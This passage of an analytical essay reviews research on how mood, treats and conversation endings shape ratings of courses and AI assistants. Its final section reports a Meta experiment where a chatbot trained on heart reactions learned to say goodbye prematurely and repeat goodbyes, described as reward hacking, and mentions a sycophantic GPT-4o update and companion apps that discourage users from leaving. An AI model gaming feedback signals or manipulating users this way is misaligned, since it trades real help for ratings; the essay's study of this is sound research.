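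Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee (2007) ran a similar experiment on course evaluations, which the blog post *A sweet way for teachers to improve* (2022) quotes at length. In the ninth week of teaching, students in three courses at the University of Illinois at Chicago filled in an informal nine-question evaluation, with scores from 1 to 5. In half of the discussion sections, the experimenter first passed around a bag of small chocolate bars. He said they were left over from another event and he wanted to get rid of them. He stressed that the chocolate was his own so that students would not think it came from their teachers.

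Each course had one professor and two discussion sections with the same teaching assistant, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments* (2007). The students evaluated only the lectures, so those who got chocolate and those who didn't were rating the same lectures.

The average rating was 4.07 with chocolate and 3.85 without, the same difference as if 22 in every 100 students had given one point more. Youmans and Jee reported an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, although dividing the difference by the spread of the ratings gives about 0.25. The result was borderline significant (p = 0.05), but the p-value was calculated as if about 100 students were independent, when the experimenter gave out chocolate by section and there were only six sections. If the sections with chocolate happened to meet at a better time of day, that could have produced the same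 difference in ratings.

Jee told the student newspaper The Sundial (*Many people love chocolate, but could it change your mind*) that some instructors bring treats to the last class, when students often fill in the official evaluations. He suspected that these instructors benefit. He thought universities should collect evaluations under controlled conditions, but he didn't want to discourage treats.

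The only replication with a reported outcome, *Food or Thought?* (Wood, Kiggins and Kickham, 2016), found that chocolate had a very slight positive effect on ratings of instructors, which was not statistically significant. Ratings did depend on how politically partisan students thought the instructor was. The conference abstract doesn't say how many students took part, so we can't tell whether the study had the roughly 145 per group needed to reliably detect an effect of 0.33. Another conference abstract, *Does Distributing Chocolate in Class Boost Instructor Course Ratings?* (2018), criticizes "considerable shortcomings" in the original experiment and describes a test with a larger and more varied sample, but gives no result.

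Weather may matter more for ratings of a service, course or product than it does for life satisfaction. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found that students' evaluations of their professors varied with the weather on the day they filled in the form.

### Cookies during the lesson

The largest published effects come from a medical school in Germany. Manuel Wenk, the senior researcher, told Tes (*Giving out biscuits improves teacher ratings*) that a colleague gave the same talk every summer and winter and got much better evaluations in winter. The only difference Wenk could see was that the colleague brought chocolate in December. Students may be more cheerful just before Christmas anyway, but a randomized trial can control for that.

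In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching* (2018), Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues randomly divided 118 third-year students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten groups had free access to 500 grams of chocolate cookies during the session. All the groups had the same teachers, content and course material. Afterward, 112 students completed a 38-question evaluation.

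| What students rated | Cookies | No cookies | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 113.4 | 109.2 | 0.68 |
| Course material | 10.1 | 8.4 | 0.66 |
| Course overall | 224.5 | 217.2 | 0.51 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001, 0.001 and 0.008). The blog Supply Side Liberal gives a smaller average effect of 0.38 standard deviations (p = 0.028). It also points out that Hessler and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, so they could have chosen the comparisons that came out best. It calls for a much larger trial.

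The published p-values roughly match a calculation that treats the 112 students as independent, but students in the same group shared a room, a lesson and a plate of cookies. If the ratings of two students in the same group correlate at ρ, the uncertainty in the comparison grows by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of students per group. With about 5.6 students per group and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.39. The difference for the course overall would then no longer be significant (p of about 0.07), while those for teachers and material would still be (about 0.02). Nobody has reported the actual correlation, so this is only an indication of how fragile the results are.

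The effects of chocolate and cookies on course ratings look larger than the effect of mood on life satisfaction, but the life satisfaction effect also looked large until researchers repeated the early studies with bigger samples. The effects on course ratings may also shrink in larger studies.

### Good mood, good service or gratitude

A treat may raise a rating because it is part of what people are rating, not because they mistake their mood for an opinion. A session with cookies is more pleasant than one without, so a student who gives it a higher overall rating has made no error. A higher rating of the course material is harder to justify, because the material was the same with or without cookies.

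People may also give higher ratings to repay a gift. Royal College's *#KeyLIMEPodcast 201*, a podcast on medical education, summarizes a commentary on the cookie trial in which Maggie Bartlett discusses gifts, reciprocity and relationship building as well as the physical effects of sugar and fat. Students who assumed that the teachers had brought the cookies might have rated them generously out of gratitude. The lecturers could presumably see the cookies too, and may have taught a little better because their students were contented.

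An experiment by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt shows how to distinguish gratitude from mood. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, 740 students in Munich took part in a laboratory game in which some chose between two products on behalf of a "client", played by another student. When the maker of one product had given them a small gift, they tended to favor that product, even at the client's expense. A good mood should have made both products look better, so this preference suggests that they felt they owed the giver something.

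By this test, the chocolate experiment is better evidence about mood than the cookie trial, because a stranger supplied the chocolate and the professor's ratings still rose. Students might have wanted to please the stranger by handing in a friendly form, but they had no reason to thank the professor. The gifts in the shopping mall are better evidence still, since praising a television is not a way to thank someone for a notepad. No experiment here gave one group a treat from the teacher and another group the same treat from a stranger, which would show how much gratitude adds.

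An extra can lower a product's rating if people see it as part of the product. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of shoppers rated an excellent bed on its own and another group rated the same bed together with a fairly good chest. The bed on its own got the higher rating. The second group seems to have averaged the two items instead of adding them up. The small study of chocolate bars and bubblegum found the same pattern, but larger experiments did not reproduce that result, so the effect may depend on the product.

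An assistant's friendly last message could raise its rating in any of these ways, including by making the user feel that a thumbs-down would be rude. We can't tell from a higher rating which of them was responsible.

### When a good mood lowers a rating

A passing mood usually shifts a rating in the same direction as the mood, which psychologists call assimilation, but it can also shift the rating the opposite way, which they call contrast. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that the direction depends largely on whether people notice where the feeling came from and what they do about it.

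| What people make of the feeling | Effect on the rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They don't notice its source | Toward the mood | A cartoon seems funnier after a talk in a happy voice |
| They see that its source is irrelevant | Little or none | An interviewer mentions the rain |
| They suspect a bias and correct too much | Away from the mood | A cheerful reviewer marks a product down to be fair |
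| They compare the thing with the source | Away from the mood | Home seems nicer after a dirty laboratory |

In the experiment in the first row, one group heard a philosophy talk in a happy voice and another heard it in a sad voice. The voice changed listeners' moods and their reactions to humor, but they did not realize it had affected them.

The clearest case of contrast is a 1983 experiment by Manstead, Wagner and McDonald. People liked funny film clips more after a clip that had made them feel bad than after one that had made them feel good. If mood had carried over, they would have liked the comedy more after the pleasant clip. But they may have been comparing the clips themselves, since comedy is likely to seem funnier next to something miserable.

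The same reasoning could explain why the smelly laboratory lowered women's satisfaction with their lives but not with their housing, since a room is a standard for judging other rooms but not for judging a whole life. The housing result is less reliable than most retellings suggest. The original abstract of *Soccer, rooms, and the quality of your life* describes the effects on specific areas of life as "weak and non-significant".

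This suggests a rough rule that a feeling tends to carry over into the rating when it comes from something unlike the thing being rated, but tends to become a standard of comparison when it comes from something similar. Chocolate should therefore raise a lecture's rating, because the two are hard to compare. But someone who has just had a delightful conversation with one AI assistant may compare the next one to it and rate it more harshly, despite being in a good mood.

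Västfjäll and colleagues propose that mood has the most influence when people's feelings about the thing itself are weak or mixed. In an experiment on donations, people in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood when the appeal was for an unidentified victim, but not when it was for a named person in a photograph. They reported the experiment at a conference in 2008 and call it initial support. If the idea is right, an incidental good mood would raise ratings most after forgettable conversations, such as one about converting ounces to grams. It would have less effect when the user already had strong feelings about the conversation, for example because the assistant had just deleted their thesis.

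That seems to conflict with the pain experiments, which suggested that a softer ending would help most after a bad conversation, but the two predictions are about different effects. Relief at the end of a bad experience is a feeling about the experience itself, and contrast with what came before could strengthen that relief. A good mood with some other cause can be outweighed by what the user already feels about the conversation.

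### Cheerful customer-service bots

*Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) tested whether a chatbot gets better ratings if it sounds happy to help. Companies generally advise human employees to express positive emotion. The researchers expected this to work less well for a bot, because its cheerfulness may spread to the customer but may also violate the customer's expectation that machines don't have feelings.

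Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) describes the three experiments. The cheerful agents used words such as "excited", "delighted", "happy" and "glad", along with more exclamation points. In the first experiment, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an online order. The researchers randomly assigned them to a cheerful or neutral agent and told them it was either a human or a bot. The participants then rated service quality and their overall satisfaction. Cheerfulness helped when people were told the agent was human, but had no effect when they were told it was a bot.

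With about 39 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.64 standard deviations or more, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from a cheerful bot as large as the cookies' effect on the overall course rating. The difference between humans and bots is the more informative finding.

The second experiment suggests that the average effect can be zero because positive and negative effects cancel out. In it, 88 people imagined returning a textbook and chatted with either a cheerful or a neutral bot. They then answered questions about whether they saw such an interaction as more like a social relationship or a transaction. Those who leaned toward a social relationship tended to appreciate the cheerful bot, while those who wanted a transaction had a worse experience with it. Because people answered these questions after the chat, the bot's tone may have influenced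 their answers. Still, if the pattern is real, the same cheerful tone could raise one company's ratings and lower another's, depending on its customers.

In the third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, the researchers found that violated expectations helped explain why the cheerful bots did less good than human agents would have. Another possible reason is that moods influence judgments most when people overlook their source, and the source is easy to notice when a bot says it is delighted while dealing with a missing parcel.

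Han, Yin and Zhang completed these experiments before ChatGPT was released, and their explanation depends on what people expect of a machine. People who chat with a warm, fluent assistant every day may no longer find its warmth strange. The penalty for violating expectations would then shrink, while the contagion would remain. The cheerful wording also seems to have run through the whole conversation. A bot that was businesslike until the problem was solved, and only then said it was glad to have helped, might suit even customers who wanted a transaction.

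## Which turns of an AI conversation shape its final rating?

A few research teams have asked people to rate single turns of a conversation as well as the whole, to compare how much each turn affects the overall rating. In two of three studies from 2022, the later turns mattered most, while in the third the earlier ones did. More recent studies link a single poor reply to a much lower overall rating. It is still unclear whether the last turn matters because it comes last or because users often learn then whether the assistant has helped.

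### Three studies from 2022

These studies predate ChatGPT. One used early chatbots, and in the other two a person played the assistant.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with three versions of Facebook's BlenderBot and with the model underlying it. The workers opened with "Hi!" and exchanged six messages with the bot. They marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like and interesting as it arrived, so these were true momentary ratings. They then answered similar questions about the bot as a whole on a scale from 1 to 5.

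Smith and colleagues used all six turns in one regression to predict the final rating. Later turns generally had larger coefficients, whereas the coefficients would be about equal if people simply averaged the turns. The researchers suggest a possible recency bias, in which workers remembered the most recent turns best. They graph the coefficients without reporting their values, and the data come from only about 270 conversations.

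Other things could produce the same pattern. The first replies were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a bot's quality, so ratings of them are mostly noise, and noise shrinks a coefficient. For example, the largest BlenderBot did badly against a much smaller one on the first turn, apparently because it said "Hi" less often. By the sixth reply, workers had also formed an opinion of the bot, which may have influenced how they rated that reply. The last momentary rating would then partly measure the same overall opinion as the final one.

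In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) studied 40 conversations in which one person recommended movies to another. Five outside annotators read each conversation and rated three of the recommender's replies, then the conversation as a whole. A successful suggestion in the final turn counted more toward the overall rating than success in earlier turns, though the researchers give no coefficient. In 10.8% of their comments, annotators mentioned success in the last exchange as a reason for their rating.

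A successful suggestion here means a movie that the seeker accepts, so this result reflects the outcome of the suggestion at least as much as its position in the conversation. The annotators also hadn't taken part in the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about how people remember their own experiences.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite pattern in a larger dataset. In 1,131 Chinese-language conversations, 51 people brought their own questions to human agents, who looked up the answers online and replied as if they were an AI system. Afterward, the users rated each turn and then the whole session, and outside annotators did the same.

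The researchers predicted session ratings from a weighted sum of turn ratings. In a session of *n* turns, the weight of turn *t* was

w = λ × exp[a(t − τ)²] / Σ exp[a(u − τ)²] + (1 − λ) / n,

where the sum runs over all turns *u*. If λ is zero, this is a plain average. Otherwise the weights can rise, fall, peak or dip over the session, depending on *a* and τ. The predictions were better when the early turns had more weight.

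Weighting the turns by position improved predictions only slightly. In picking the more satisfying of two sessions by the same user, a plain average of the user's own turn ratings was right 86.6% of the time, and weighting raised this to 87.8%. With the outside annotators' turn ratings, the figures were 66.5% and 68.0%. As Chu and colleagues acknowledge, users who have just rated every turn are likely to refer to those ratings when they rate the session, which would make averaging seem closer to how people naturally judge a session than it is.

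The turn that gives people what they came for may matter most to the rating, which could explain both the search and the movie results. Someone looking for information probably asks their most important question first, while someone looking for a movie is often finished once they accept a suggestion.

### One poor reply

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations with language models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations about their own work, writing and personal problems. After each conversation, they rated the empathy of every reply from 1 to 5, or marked empathy as irrelevant to that reply, and then rated the assistant's empathy overall.

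Conversations with at least one reply rated poor or very poor had overall empathy ratings 1.142 standard deviations lower, or 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale after adjusting for the model, the topic and the participant's characteristics. Such a reply also predicted lower ratings of task success, engagement and how positive the interaction had been, and less willingness to use the assistant again.

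The 0.66-point difference could reflect either a strong effect of the worst moment or simple averaging. Participants considered empathy relevant for 45.9% of the 6,997 turns, or about 4.6 per conversation. If one of those ratings falls from 4 to 2, the average falls by 0.43 points, so an average of one and a half such replies per affected conversation would produce the whole difference. Suh and colleagues recorded only whether a conversation had a poor reply, and their model didn't include the average of the other replies or the poor reply's position. The result is also about perceived empathy, not satisfaction.

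One participant did describe an effect of the ending. The assistant told them at the end of a chat that they were doing great work and should keep going, and they said this encouragement helped them leave the conversation in a positive way.

In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) also found that particular moments were associated with ratings of a whole session. Forty people used an AI diary companion for four months and rated their 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. Randomly varying how much of the earlier conversations the companion could draw on made practically no difference to the ratings. But when a user mentioned an earlier conversation, the session's rating was 0.56 standard deviations higher if the companion's reply showed that it remembered than if it did not (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.98).

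The companion's reminders of earlier topics did not reliably raise ratings. In the eight sessions with a badly timed reminder, ratings were about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Some of these reminders interrupted a new topic, and others came when the user was trying to wrap up. These comparisons rest on very few sessions (48 for the comparison of replies that did or didn't show memory), and the researchers did not randomize the moments themselves.

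### The course of the whole conversation

In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) studied how about 2,100 conversations with an assistant developed. The conversations averaged 8.7 turns, and the data included users' own satisfaction ratings but no ratings of individual turns. They represented the meaning of each message as a list of numbers and measured the distances between messages, and between each message and the user's stated goal.

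A model given only these distances, repetition and timing picked the higher-rated conversation 68.2% of the time. A language model that read the transcripts was right 70.0% of the time, and the two combined reached 80.2%. So the course of a conversation contains information about user satisfaction that the language model did not extract from the text.

Gooding and Grefenstette found that satisfaction was highest when the first reply was far from the user's request but the rest of the conversation was steady, and lowest when a good first reply came before a conversation that jumped around. They conclude that users reward an assistant for recovering from an early mistake. This fits the peak-end rule, but a conversation with one bad reply followed by several good ones also has a good average. It is harder to explain by averaging why recovery did better than a good start followed by an equally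 steady conversation. But the researchers selected this pattern because it was among the strongest of many they tested, so they have probably overestimated its size.

One study found signs that a single highly relevant reply could raise satisfaction with a casual conversation, even if the rest of it wandered off topic. The study calls these replies peak moments, but it inferred them from distances between messages and did not ask users which moments had felt best.

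The study's results for the last reply are a reason not to read too much into endings. Ratings were higher when the final reply was further from the user's goal. This may be because successful conversations tend to end with a friendly goodbye. If the user wanted to fix a printer, for example, "Glad it worked, have a good one!" has little to do with that goal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ratings were also higher when replies were further from the goal on average across the whole conversation.

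Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, estimated separate weights for the beginning, middle and end of a conversation. Each of the 334 participants had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot about assigned topics such as gratitude or depression. After each conversation, they answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model scored how positive each of the participant's own messages was, from 0 to 10.

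The researchers compared the first message with a neutral score of 5 and later messages with the first. The weights were 2.20 for the first message, 0.55 for the average of the middle ones (not statistically significant) and 0.97 for the last. This looks like a strong advantage for beginnings, but the first message appears in all three terms:

2.20(first − 5) + 0.55(middle − first) + 0.97(last − first) = 0.68 × first + 0.55 × middle + 0.97 × last − 11.

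If the weights are in the original units, the last message has the largest weight when each part has its own term, but the three weights are too uncertain to rank with confidence. The last message came just before the happiness question, so the same mood could have shaped both the message and the answer. The question also measured mood rather than satisfaction, though mood may influence a satisfaction rating.

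### Data for a peak-end test

A proper test must include the ratings of the best or worst turn and the last turn, plus the average rating, in the same regression, as in the studies of everyday happiness. Several datasets have at least some of these ratings. One of the largest is from *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), which covers an earlier generation of assistants.

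| Data | Conversations | Who rated single turns | Who rated the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodigutla and colleagues | 3,129 | Experts | Users |
| Smith and colleagues | About 270 | Users, during the chat | Users |
| Chu and colleagues | 1,131 | Users and outsiders, afterward | Users and outsiders |
| Suh and colleagues | 695 | Users, afterward (empathy) | Users (mainly empathy) |
| Gooding and Grefenstette | About 2,100 | Nobody | Users |
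| Sumida and colleagues | 1,872 | Nobody | Users |

Suh and colleagues have the best recent data for this purpose, because the same users rated both the individual replies and the whole conversation. The team offers an anonymized set of 672 conversations to other researchers. But 604 of these had an average reply rating of good or very good, so the set includes few bad conversations.

Users in *MemUse* rated about 47 sessions each, so researchers could compare each person's sessions with one another instead of comparing generous raters with strict ones. However, Sumida and colleagues excluded nine of the 40 users from their satisfaction analysis because those users gave nearly the same rating every time.

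Someone would also have to score the turns, which a language model could do. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes a model that predicts a user's score for a reply from the conversation so far, the user's profile and a memory of their other sessions. But predicted scores contain errors, and these affect the last turn's score more than the average of several turns. The last turn could then look less important than it was.

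### What the last turn reveals

Even with perfect turn ratings, a more basic problem would remain, because users can have good reason to give the last turn a lot of weight. It often shows whether the task succeeded, as when the final suggestion gets the printer working.

Suppose ratings depend on the average turn and on whether the problem was solved, with no extra weight for the ending:

rating = a + b × mean + s × solved,

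where "solved" is 1 or 0. A researcher who doesn't know which problems were solved includes the last turn's score instead. The ending then appears to have an extra weight of s × δ, where δ is how much the chance of success rises for each extra point on the last turn when the mean stays the same. If a solution adds 1.5 points to the rating and each point on the last turn makes a solution 20 percentage points more likely, the extra weight is 0.3. A regression would show a clear end effect although nobody had overweighted the end.

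This problem can be large, as in the movie conversations, where task completion correlated 0.83 with annotators' overall impression. Siro and colleagues also recorded whether the recommender made a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges. When it didn't, 64% of conversations still counted as satisfactory, and annotators' comments suggest that a slow start mattered little if the seeker eventually got a suggestion.

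Asking users whether the task succeeded helps only partly, because they answer with the same overall impression in mind. In the *SENSE-7* data, overall empathy ratings correlated 0.62 with agreement that the task had been successful. An empathetic assistant may really be more useful, but users may also judge the task more successful because the assistant seemed kind. A measure that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, would be better.

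### Who stays long enough to rate

Users also decide which turn is the last. Chu and colleagues describe this decision with a simple model. After each turn, a person continues only if they still have patience and do not yet have what they need:

chance of continuing = p × (1 − s),

where *p* is the chance that they still have patience and *s* is the chance that they are already satisfied. If *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.3, 63% of users continue. Of the 37% who stop, 30 percentage points have what they need and 7 have just had enough. The last turn is therefore a different kind of event for different people.

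This may be why length is not consistently related to satisfaction. In the search conversations, unsatisfied users received fewer replies than satisfied ones (2.62 versus 3.15), perhaps because they gave up. In the *SENSE-7* data, conversations with a poor reply were longer (11.7 turns versus 9.5), perhaps because people kept trying. One participant preparing for a backpacking trip needed four rounds of feedback to get a detailed plan.

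People who give up may never rate the conversation. Imagine that 100 users get a useless third reply. Sixty close the window without rating the conversation, and the other 40 carry on, get a good answer and give it a 4 out of 5. The ratings data contain only those 40 conversations, each with a bad middle, a good ending and a high rating. Anyone analyzing them would conclude that a bad middle does little harm, because the 60 users it drove away are missing.

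Paid studies reduce this problem by requiring a rating. Bodigutla and colleagues, for instance, had users rate every session, whatever its outcome. But participants can still drop out. In *SENSE-7*, 151 people submitted at least one conversation, and the analysis covers only the 109 who completed the study.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Randomizing the ending avoids these problems. Users would bring their own tasks to an assistant and click a button when they were finished. The software would then randomly show either a plain closing message or a warm one, with no further help in either. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in everything that happened earlier, including whether the task succeeded. Any difference in ratings would be due to the closing message.

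That would show whether a warm ending raises ratings, but not whether warmth affects ratings more at the end than earlier. A third group should get the warm message in the middle to test this.

| Group | Middle of the conversation | End of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain message | Plain message |
| Warm middle | Warm message | Plain message |
| Warm end | Plain message | Warm message |

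If people average the turns, the warm message should raise the rating by the same amount in the middle or at the end. If they overweight the ending, the group that receives the message at the end should give higher ratings than the group that receives it in the middle. This comparison is harder to control, because a kind word halfway through may change what the user writes next. Researchers could prevent that by using a fixed task with prepared replies, but this would make the conversation less natural.

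Users should answer separate questions about how pleasant the conversation was and whether it solved their problem. If a warm goodbye raises only the pleasantness ratings, it may simply have made the conversation more pleasant. If users also report more solved problems, but an independent check finds no increase, they are mistaking pleasantness for help. Asking a random half of the users the next day would show whether the effect lasts. Researchers should also count how many people in each group give a rating, since a warm goodbye might persuade more of them to respond.

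The ratings have to come from the users themselves, because outsiders judge conversations differently. Even when three annotators in the search study independently gave a session the same grade, the user had given that grade only 62% of the time (91% when the researchers merged the top two grades). *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) reports that average turn ratings matched outsiders' ratings of whole conversations reasonably well, but not users' ratings. One explanation it offers is that outsiders could reread the conversation, while users who had spoken with the bot could forget parts of it. Showing outsiders transcripts with different endings would be cheaper, but could therefore miss the effect of the ending on users' ratings.

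The experiment would need to be large. If a warm goodbye affected ratings only as much as mood seems to affect reported life satisfaction, detecting the effect would again take about 700 ratings per group. If a warm message in the middle had half that effect, showing that warmth matters more at the end would take about 2,800 ratings per group. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, that means 280,000 conversations per group, which is realistic only for a company with a popular assistant.

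Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The tests of cheerful customer-service bots come closest, but they varied the tone of the whole conversation, not just its ending. AI companies routinely compare versions of their products on randomly chosen users, so one of them may already have the answer.

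## Does training on user reactions change how an assistant ends conversations?

In a large experiment, Meta trained its chatbot to earn more heart reactions from users, and it began to say goodbye more often, ask fewer follow-up questions and sometimes end conversations that had barely begun. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to close conversations from users' reactions, but much weaker evidence that the habit exploits how people remember conversations, because users tend to give hearts when they are leaving anyway. Companies that reward longer conversations create the opposite incentive, and several companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user from leaving.

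### What the last turn is worth

Suppose that users rate a ten-turn conversation according to this formula:

rating = 0.6 × mean + 0.2 × peak + 0.2 × end.

The weights are illustrative, since nobody has reliably measured them for AI conversations. Making an ordinary turn one point better raises the mean by 0.1 and the rating by 0.06. Making the last turn one point better raises the rating by 0.26, of which 0.06 comes through the mean and 0.20 through the end. A one-point improvement to the peak also raises the rating by 0.26. If the last turn is already the peak, improving it by one point raises the rating by 0.46.

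Compared with a plain mean, which would give every turn a weight of 0.10, the formula gives an ordinary turn 40% less weight and the last turn 2.6 times as much.

Training would shift improvement toward the end of the conversation. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, and for small changes this penalty grows roughly with the square of the change. With a limited amount of change, the model then earns the most reward by improving each turn in proportion to how much it affects the reward. With a plain mean, each of the ten turns would get 10% of the total improvement. With the formula above, the last turn and the peak each get 26%, and the eight ordinary turns share the remaining 48%. Large changes to a few turns also use up the limit faster than small changes to many, so the average turn would improve 22% less than with a plain mean.

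So far, only a better turn can raise the rating. To include mood, let the turn scores measure usefulness and add a term:

rating = 0.6 × mean + 0.2 × peak + 0.2 × end + 0.1 × mood,

where mood is the number of points above or below neutral that the user feels when the rating prompt appears. A sign-off that lifts the user's mood by three points adds 0.3 to the rating without making any turn more useful. To earn the same 0.3 through usefulness, the assistant would have to improve five ordinary turns by one point each. That may be impossible if the user's problem is hard, whereas a warm sentence is always available.

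An assistant can also influence when a conversation ends. For the five-turn conversation scored 6, 6, 8, 6 and 4, the formula without mood gives a rating of 6.0. If the assistant had wrapped up after the third turn, the rating would have been 7.2, even if the user still had two questions to ask. A plain mean would have risen only from 6.0 to 6.7, so the formula rewards stopping at a high point more strongly than a plain mean does.

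### What the argument assumes

This argument works only if the end of a conversation has extra weight in users' ratings or if mood affects those ratings, and there is little evidence of either in AI conversations. It also depends on developers training on the ratings or using them to choose which version to release.

Training must then be able to credit the final message. If a user gives one rating after ten turns and training credits all ten replies equally, a good ending also reinforces whatever the assistant wrote in the previous nine. Given enough conversations, the last reply's influence would still show up, because conversations with good endings would get higher ratings whatever came before, but the signal would be noisy. A heart on a single reply lets training credit that reply much more directly, even when the user means it as thanks for the whole conversation.

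Han and colleagues, who ran the Meta experiment, recognized this difficulty. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so any preference between them must come from the responses themselves. Hearts come from separate conversations, so a reward model may credit a reply for something that happened earlier in the conversation.

To see how much the lack of pairs matters, the team took a public dataset of paired responses, randomly discarded one response from each pair, and labeled the rest as preferred or not. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the pairs, which suggests that the lack of pairs matters little. But annotators had chosen between two final responses, so every label was about the final response. A user's heart reaction may be about the whole conversation,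 which the test doesn't cover.

The assistant also needs to recognize when a conversation is ending. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Users said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the other two sets. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, but most conversations ended without one. An assistant therefore often can't tell that a reply will be its last, and training that rewards good endings may make many replies sound like endings.

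### Three versions of Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. That weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

The reward model that predicted hearts had done well in earlier checks. It scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. However, the developers had not trained any of those ten directly to earn hearts, and a measure that predicts users' reactions well can stop doing so once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

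The team then randomly assigned users to one of the three new versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

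Even the aggressive version rarely got a heart. At the baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version would get about 1,097, an increase of 9.7% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%), and the aggressive version about 1,280, an increase of 28% (18.7% to 37.4%). Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but they had assigned users, not prompts, and one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger. With a stricter calculation, the interval for the 28% increase would probably still exclude zero, but the interval for the 9.7% increase might not.

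Both versions trained on heart reactions ended their replies with roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?". Their replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

Some of the endings made no sense. In one, a user who had chatted with the bot earlier greeted it again. The baseline version returned the greeting and asked how the user was. A heart-trained version said hello, told the user it had been nice chatting, and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version replied with repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. They saw such repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version.

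The habit likely came from the reward model's training data, where the researchers found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The three versions' training differed only in the weight on hearts, and goodbyes became more common as that weight increased. This is strong evidence that training on hearts caused the change, but the team trained only one model at each weight, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

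### The cost in helpfulness

Han and colleagues describe the fall in the helpfulness score as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned to predict which of two responses an annotator would prefer, and in models of this kind a difference in score can be turned into a probability:

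chance of preferring the higher-scoring response = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)).

If the published scores are on the model's original scale, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and aggressive versions means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. The aggressive version therefore seems noticeably but not dramatically less helpful than the baseline.

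These are a model's predictions for a fixed set of prompts, and nobody checked whether the live users had solved their problems. The goodbyes also may not have caused the lower scores. Han and colleagues suggest that giving hearts more weight leaves less room for training to improve helpfulness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its withdrawn GPT-4o update, saying that the new reward signal had weakened others that had kept excessive agreement with users in check.

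The reward model trained on hearts was bad at distinguishing factual from nonfactual replies, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### How many hearts did the goodbyes earn?

The word "bye" can directly explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If a reply containing it is twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the total number of hearts by about 2%, far less than the 28% that Han and colleagues observed. For the moderate version, the same calculation gives an increase of about 1%, compared with the 9.7% observed.

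The cheerful tone probably explains more. But counting "bye" misses replies that close in other words, such as "Have a wonderful day!" The drop in follow-up questions suggests that closing was much more common than the 2.8% figure implies.

Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt, so closing conversations early could raise that rate even if users gave no more hearts. If one conversation in 100 gets a heart and conversations average ten prompts, there is one heart per 1,000 prompts. If early goodbyes cut the average to eight prompts, the same number of hearts makes one per 800 prompts, a 25% increase. There is no evidence that conversations became this much shorter, but counting hearts per user as well as per prompt would rule out this possibility.

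### Learning when hearts arrive

The experiment shows that the chatbot learned to write the kind of reply that had received hearts, but not that those replies improved anyone's retrospective rating of the conversation.

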